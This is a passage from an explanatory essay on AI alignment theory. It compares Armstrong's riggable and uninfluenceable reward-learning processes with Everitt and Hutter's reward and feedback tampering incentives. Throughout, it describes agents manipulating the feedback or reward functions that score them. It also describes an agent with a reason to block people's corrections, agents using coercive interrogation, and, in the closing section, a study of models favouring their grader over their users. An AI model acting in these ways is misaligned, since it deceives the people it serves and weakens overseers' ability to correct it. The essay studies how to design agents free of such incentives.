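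To evaluate a plan, the agent predicts the states and feedback that the plan would produce. It uses these to infer Θ*, and from Θ* it predicts the feedback that the safe policy would have received. The naive reward model turns that hypothetical feedback into a reward function, which the agent applies to the states it predicted for the actual plan. In the diagram, most nodes have two copies, one actual and one hypothetical. Rewards depend on the actual states and the hypothetical feedback, so the only paths from actual feedback to reward go through the agent's later actions.

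On the grid, the safe policy stays in the left half, where it can meet only the expert, so the hypothetical feedback always comes from the expert, even if the agent itself visits the fool. Everitt and Hutter note that this has a similar causal structure to an earlier proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which people put a written description of their values in a hidden envelope and the agent tries to work out what it says and follow it.

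The counterfactual approach requires a model good enough to predict what would have happened under a policy the agent isn't following. Everitt and colleagues expect the computation to be about as demanding as full Bayesian inference. The agent still needs a likelihood to get from actual feedback to hypothetical feedback, but some errors in that likelihood matter less, because Θ* is only an intermediate step. The naive reward model's task is also easier, because its only input is feedback that a safe policy would have produced, which can be taken at face value.

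In the numerical appendix, all three repaired agents assign a value of 0 to asking the fool and try for diamonds instead. This assumes that the agent that infers Θ* has a correct likelihood and that the counterfactual agent has a safe policy that doesn't visit the fool. Because the designs have different weaknesses, Everitt and Hutter suggest running them together and letting them vote on actions or veto one another's proposals.

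### The 2021 revision

In the expanded 2021 version, Everitt and Hutter, now with Kumar and Krakovna, treat feedback tampering as a form of reward function tampering, since in both cases the agent changes the function that scores it. They call both the direct inference of Θ* and the counterfactual design "uninfluenceable learning", and again credit Armstrong and his co-authors.

The revision also makes three assumptions about the feedback data explicit. First, the data must be private to the agent, because if other people could see them and react, the feedback would affect the state of the world and open another path to reward. Second, the data must carry no information about how the world changes from one state to the next. Otherwise, even an agent that ignored changes to its reward function could use future feedback to plan better, and would have a reason to influence it. Third, the reward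 function must not reward the data themselves, since an agent rewarded for receiving praise would have a direct incentive to obtain it. The 2019 version stated counterparts of the first and third assumptions, but they were about the reward function rather than feedback.

Agents that use uninfluenceable learning still have an incentive to gather information, and the revised paper acknowledges that they may do so by undesirable means, such as forceful interrogation. Under these definitions, an agent that interrogates its user to learn what the user wants isn't tampering with the feedback, because it is making the feedback more informative.

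## The comparison: how the two accounts translate and where they part

Armstrong's account tests a learning process by its probabilities, whereas Everitt and Hutter's tests an agent design by the arrows in a causal graph. Armstrong and colleagues briefly connect the two in *Pitfalls*, where they write that being riggable is "akin to" having a feedback tampering incentive, and that the tampering paper's uninfluenceable and counterfactual designs both meet their own definition of uninfluenceable. In his May 2020 post, Armstrong tries to show why by rewriting one causal graph until it matches the other.

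### The translation

The two graphs differ first in timing. In *Pitfalls*, the agent ends up with one reward function, which scores the complete history. Everitt and Hutter's agent receives a reward at every step, calculated with the reward function that the feedback has produced by then. Armstrong therefore lets both R and ρ take partial histories as input. At step j, ρ assigns probabilities to the possible reward functions Rⱼ given the history hⱼ, and applying Rⱼ to hⱼ gives the reward for that step.

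The post doesn't restate unriggability for this wider setting, but the old definition can still apply. One can combine the reward functions from all the steps into a single function that scores a complete history by adding up the separate rewards. The process is then unriggable if, from any history onwards, no policy changes the expected value of that function.

Armstrong next splits each observation into a state, Sⱼ, and data, Dⱼ, as Everitt and Hutter do. The agent's actions affect the reward only through the resulting states and data.

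Everitt and Hutter's agent has a fixed rule for getting from data to a reward function. In *Pitfalls* that is the job of ρ, so Armstrong equates the two:

P_lp(R | D₁…Dⱼ, ρ) = P_rt(R | D₁…Dⱼ)

The subscripts lp and rt stand for "learning process" and "reward tampering". Armstrong calls the left-hand side simple and the right-hand side complex. He explained to a commenter that one can define P_rt in many ways, whereas P_lp only means "apply ρ", because ρ already contains all the complications.

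Armstrong matches the environment in *Pitfalls*, μ, with the tampering paper's environment and the user's reward function, Θ*, taken together. The *Pitfalls* graph has no separate place for Θ*. He groups Θ* with the environment because the agent never observes Θ*, only the feedback it produces, so for the agent Θ* is another hidden feature of the world.

In the uninfluenceable case, Armstrong matches the pair (μ, η) with the pair (environment, Θ*). He notes in a footnote that the pairs correspond but their individual members don't, because his μ carries more information than Everitt and Hutter's environment, and his η carries less than Θ*. On the grid, their environment covers the map and the movement of objects, but it can't determine what the expert will report without Θ*. Armstrong's μ includes the report. Θ* specifies what the user wants, such as only diamonds, while η can be a general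 rule, such as "reward whatever the expert would report", which is the same whatever the user wants.

For this case one can turn the informal match into a short proof, although the post doesn't give one. The user's wishes can reach the agent only through its observations, and μ already fixes the probabilities of those. Once μ is given, the history therefore adds nothing about Θ*, so

P(Θ* | hⱼ) = the sum, over environments μ, of P(Θ* | μ) × P(μ | hⱼ)

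This is Armstrong's definition of an uninfluenceable process, with P(Θ* | μ) as η.

The translation from Armstrong's formalism to the tampering graph is looser. Armstrong's ρ can depend on anything in the history, including the agent's own actions, as in the chess example where the agent can swap its reward functions. In the tampering graph, only data determine the reward function, so the data would have to include a record of the swap. One can always redescribe a process this way, but "data" then no longer means feedback from a person.

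Armstrong also lets the whole history, including past data, affect the next state. Everitt and Hutter's diagram has no arrow from data to later states, because they assume the data are private to the agent. The proof that the agent has no tampering incentive applies to Armstrong's graph only if the data are private there too.

### Is the expert-and-fool example riggable?

Neither paper applies Armstrong's test to the expert and the fool, but the test is easy to apply in the simplified grid from the previous section. In that grid, a reward function is a pair of weights, one for rocks and one for diamonds. Each weight is 1 or −1, and the four combinations are equally likely.

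| Rule for learning the weights | Expected weights after asking the expert | Expected weights after asking the fool |
|---|---|---|
| Naive reward model | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Bayesian inference with a correct likelihood | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The expert's four possible reports average to (0, 0), but the fool always reports (1, 1). The agent can therefore shift its expected reward function by choosing whom to ask, which makes the naive model riggable. With Bayesian inference, the agent learns nothing from the fool and keeps its initial average of (0, 0). This is again conservation of expected evidence, which Everitt and Hutter write as an equation that holds under any policy.

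The naive model is riggable only because of the environment in which the agent uses it. If the designer removed the fool from the grid, the same rule would be unriggable, because the expected weights would be (0, 0) whether or not the agent asked the expert.

Both tests also depend on the agent's beliefs being right. If the agent's likelihood wrongly treats the fool as reliable, the agent expects his reports to average (0, 0) too, so its learning process passes both Armstrong's test and Everitt and Hutter's. But every visit to the fool actually moves the weights to (1, 1).

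The accounts also agree that one can't detect the fault from an ordinary description of the rewards. Armstrong and colleagues point out that one can collapse any learning process into a single reward function, but can't tell from that function whether the process was riggable. In the 2021 revision, Everitt and Hutter make the same point about a Markov decision process, the standard description of a reinforcement learning problem in terms of states, actions and rewards. They describe a grid with two special tiles. Standing on one reverses the reward for rocks, and standing on the other does the same for diamonds. A standard agent makes both rewards positive and collects everything. In the ordinary description, these tiles are squares that affect the score. Using them counts as tampering only once someone specifies that they represent the reward function and that the agent isn't supposed to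 touch them.

### One learning process, three agents

The grid with the tiles also shows where the accounts part. Its initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks over diamonds, and a visit to the user corrects it. Everitt and Hutter work out what three agents would do:

- A standard agent uses the tiles and collects both rocks and diamonds.
- An agent that plans by its current reward function, and foresees that its goal may change, avoids the user and the tiles and gathers rocks.
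- A TI-ignoring agent neither avoids the user nor uses the tiles, and gathers diamonds as intended.

All three agents have the same riggable rule for updating the reward function, so Armstrong's test gives the same result for each. Everitt and Hutter's diagrams differ between the agents because they represent how each one plans.

In *Pitfalls* the way the agent plans is fixed: it maximises the score it expects under the reward function it will have learned by the end. Its counterpart in the tampering paper is an agent that, at step k, maximises

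the sum, over later steps t, of R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

The other two agents on the grid maximise

the sum, over later steps t, of R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

The TI-ignoring agent also predicts its own later actions as if they would all follow Θₖ. Armstrong's translation matches ρ and μ with their counterparts, but it doesn't cover this remedy because neither of these changes alters ρ or μ.

One could try treating the TI-ignoring agent as a series of agents, each with its current reward function as its only possible goal. Each has an uninfluenceable learning process, because it has nothing to learn. But the process that gives each agent its reward function is still riggable, so whether the design passes Armstrong's test depends on which process one examines.

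Other agents pass Armstrong's test but fail Everitt and Hutter's. One is the agent in the parents example whose fixed reward function gives 10 for hearing "banker". The parent's answer is data, and this agent's reward depends on it directly, so the diagram contains a path from asking, through the answer, to reward. Holtman's agent, which earns reward when its teacher smiles, would also pass Everitt and Hutter's test if the designer classed the smile as part of the state.

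### Average and individual effects

In a comment under Armstrong's post, Ryan Carey, who has also worked on causal influence diagrams, suggested another way to compare the accounts, using terms from the statistical study of cause and effect. An individual treatment effect is the difference a treatment makes to one person, and an average treatment effect is the mean of those differences over a group. A drug that helps half its patients and harms the other half by the same amount has individual effects but no average effect.

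Carey guessed that uninfluenceability is like requiring that the data, D, have no individual effect on the reward function, R. He added that "riggability", by which he must have meant unriggability, is like requiring no average effect. One can test this on the example of the child's career by taking the choice of parent as the treatment and each possible environment as a patient. In the table, the first letter is the mother's answer and the second is the father's.

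| Possible environments | Effect of switching from mother to father | Average effect | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| BB and DD, equally likely | None in either | None | Uninfluenceable |
| All four, equally likely | Opposite changes in BD and DB | None | Unriggable but influenceable |
| BD and DB, equally likely | Opposite changes in BD and DB | None | Unriggable but influenceable |
| BD only | Banker becomes doctor | Banker becomes doctor | Riggable |

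The first, second and fourth rows are the cases in *Pitfalls*. The third is an extra case in which the parents always disagree. The child's choice then determines its career in every environment, but the process is still unriggable because the child doesn't know which parent favours which career.

Carey's guess fits all four cases, with two amendments. The treatment has to be the agent's action, not the data, because the data are supposed to change what the agent concludes. The effect has to be on the reward function that is correct in each environment. Looking at a tossed coin, for example, has no such effect, because it changes the agent's opinion but not the coin.

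The comparison also explains why experiments can't separate the two properties. Suppose thousands of children each ask one parent, chosen at random, and half the mothers and half the fathers say "banker". These results fit parents who always agree, parents who answer independently and parents who always disagree. Each child hears only one answer, so the results don't show what the other parent would have said. An experiment like this can reveal a riggable process, since mothers and fathers would then say "banker" at different rates. But to show that a process is uninfluenceable, one has to know how the answers come about, for example that the parents agreed on them beforehand. A causal diagram is one way to state such knowledge.

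The two groups' terminology blurs this distinction. The 2021 tampering paper proposes making the expected output of the learning process the same whatever the agent does, and says Armstrong and colleagues call such processes "uninfluenceable". They actually call them "unriggable". Taken literally, the 2021 definition would allow the chess agent that swaps its reward functions and then loses on purpose. The mistake matters little, because both designs the 2021 paper recommends meet the stricter condition.

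### Is there a fact to learn?

An uninfluenceable learning process needs some fact for the agent to learn. In a 2017 discussion with Armstrong, the AI alignment researcher Jessica Taylor questioned whether human values provide one. In her account, an optimist would say that a learning process should treat a person's values as settled at the start. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning does this by having a machine help a person while inferring, from the person's behaviour, a goal that only the person knows. A pessimist would reply that people construct their ultimate values by reflecting over time, so a machine that looks for them in the initial state will learn the wrong thing.

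Taylor thought that each position was right about some values. "Narrow" values, such as whether someone is having a nice time now, plausibly exist from the start, but "ambitious" values, about how the world should go in the long run, probably don't exist in enough detail to act on. Another commenter objected that values are already implicit in the algorithm a person's brain runs, and asked why anyone should care about the result of a long reflection unless they already valued it. Taylor answered that the algorithm produces behaviour and, through reflection, also produces ambitious values. The ambitious values therefore don't cause the behaviour from which a machine would infer them. She added that caring about the reflection is a narrow value.

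Armstrong replied that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning was "bias free in principle, but not in practice". At the time, he used "bias" to mean rigging, and he thought almost all learning processes involving human interaction had such problems. His own approach was counterfactual. He said narrow values are the same in many counterfactual situations, whereas ambitious ones depend much more on the details of the counterfactual chosen.

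The rule η could pick out what a person would conclude after a year of reflection without the agent, which is a fact about the environment even if the person has no such opinion yet. A designer could define Θ* in the same way. In both formalisms, the designer would then have to decide what happens during that year, and for ambitious values the person's conclusion may depend heavily on those details.

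Carroll and colleagues drop the assumption that the person's wishes stay fixed. Their *dynamic-reward Markov decision process* has a family of reward functions, R_θ, where θ represents the person's current wishes. The same event can get different scores under different θ, and the agent can affect which θ the person comes to have. In Everitt and Hutter's diagram, this would add an arrow from the agent's actions to Θ*, so replacing the naive reward model with inference would no longer remove the incentive to tamper. The designer can choose which wishes count, but every choice has a drawback. Using the initial wishes produces the assistant that pushes Derek into poetry. If the final wishes count instead, the agent can gain by changing them, as with the future envelope. Using the wishes the person would have had without the agent brings back the problem of choosing a counterfactual.

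### Letting people correct the process

People may also discover that they designed the learning process badly. Letting them modify it while it runs would almost certainly make it riggable, so Armstrong and colleagues accept that designers who want an unriggable process must settle a great deal in advance. They leave open whether some compromise might be "almost unriggable" and easier to modify.

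Everitt and Hutter instead make the agent ignore possible changes to its learning process when it plans. Suppose that in the simplified grid the likelihood wrongly treats the fool as reliable, and the agent can reach only the fool. By its current beliefs, asking him and acting on his answer is worth 1. If people correct the likelihood first, the agent will learn nothing from him and expect 0. An agent that foresees this has a reason to prevent the correction, because doing so gains it 1 by its current beliefs. An agent that plans as if the likelihood would never change has no such reason.

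This also gives people a fallback if the inference starts to cause problems. According to the 2021 revision, they can replace it with a rule that always outputs the reward function they have currently installed. The agent then behaves like an ordinary TI-ignoring agent.

The two papers are consistent here. The agent could still influence which corrections people make, so the process as a whole remains riggable in Armstrong's sense, but the agent has no incentive to influence them.

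### Do trained models plan for reward?

Both formalisms assume an agent that chooses actions to maximise expected reward. In *Pitfalls*, the agent also knows the causal graph and the relevant probabilities. Training a system with rewards doesn't guarantee that it will plan this way, because it may instead acquire habits or other goals that happened to score well.

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research devised a test for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). If a model is trying to please its grader, the system that scores its answers during training, then changing its beliefs about the grader should change its behaviour. But a model that adopts a certain style of code after coming to believe that the grader prefers it might be seeking reward, or it might have inferred that the user likes the style too. To distinguish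 these explanations, the researchers fine-tuned models on artificial documents that gave the grader one preference and the users or developers a conflicting one.

They applied the test to versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The later versions sided with the grader more often. This is evidence that reinforcement learning can move a language model towards the kind of agent that both formalisms assume. The models only acted on their predictions of what the grader would reward, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would also try to change the grader.
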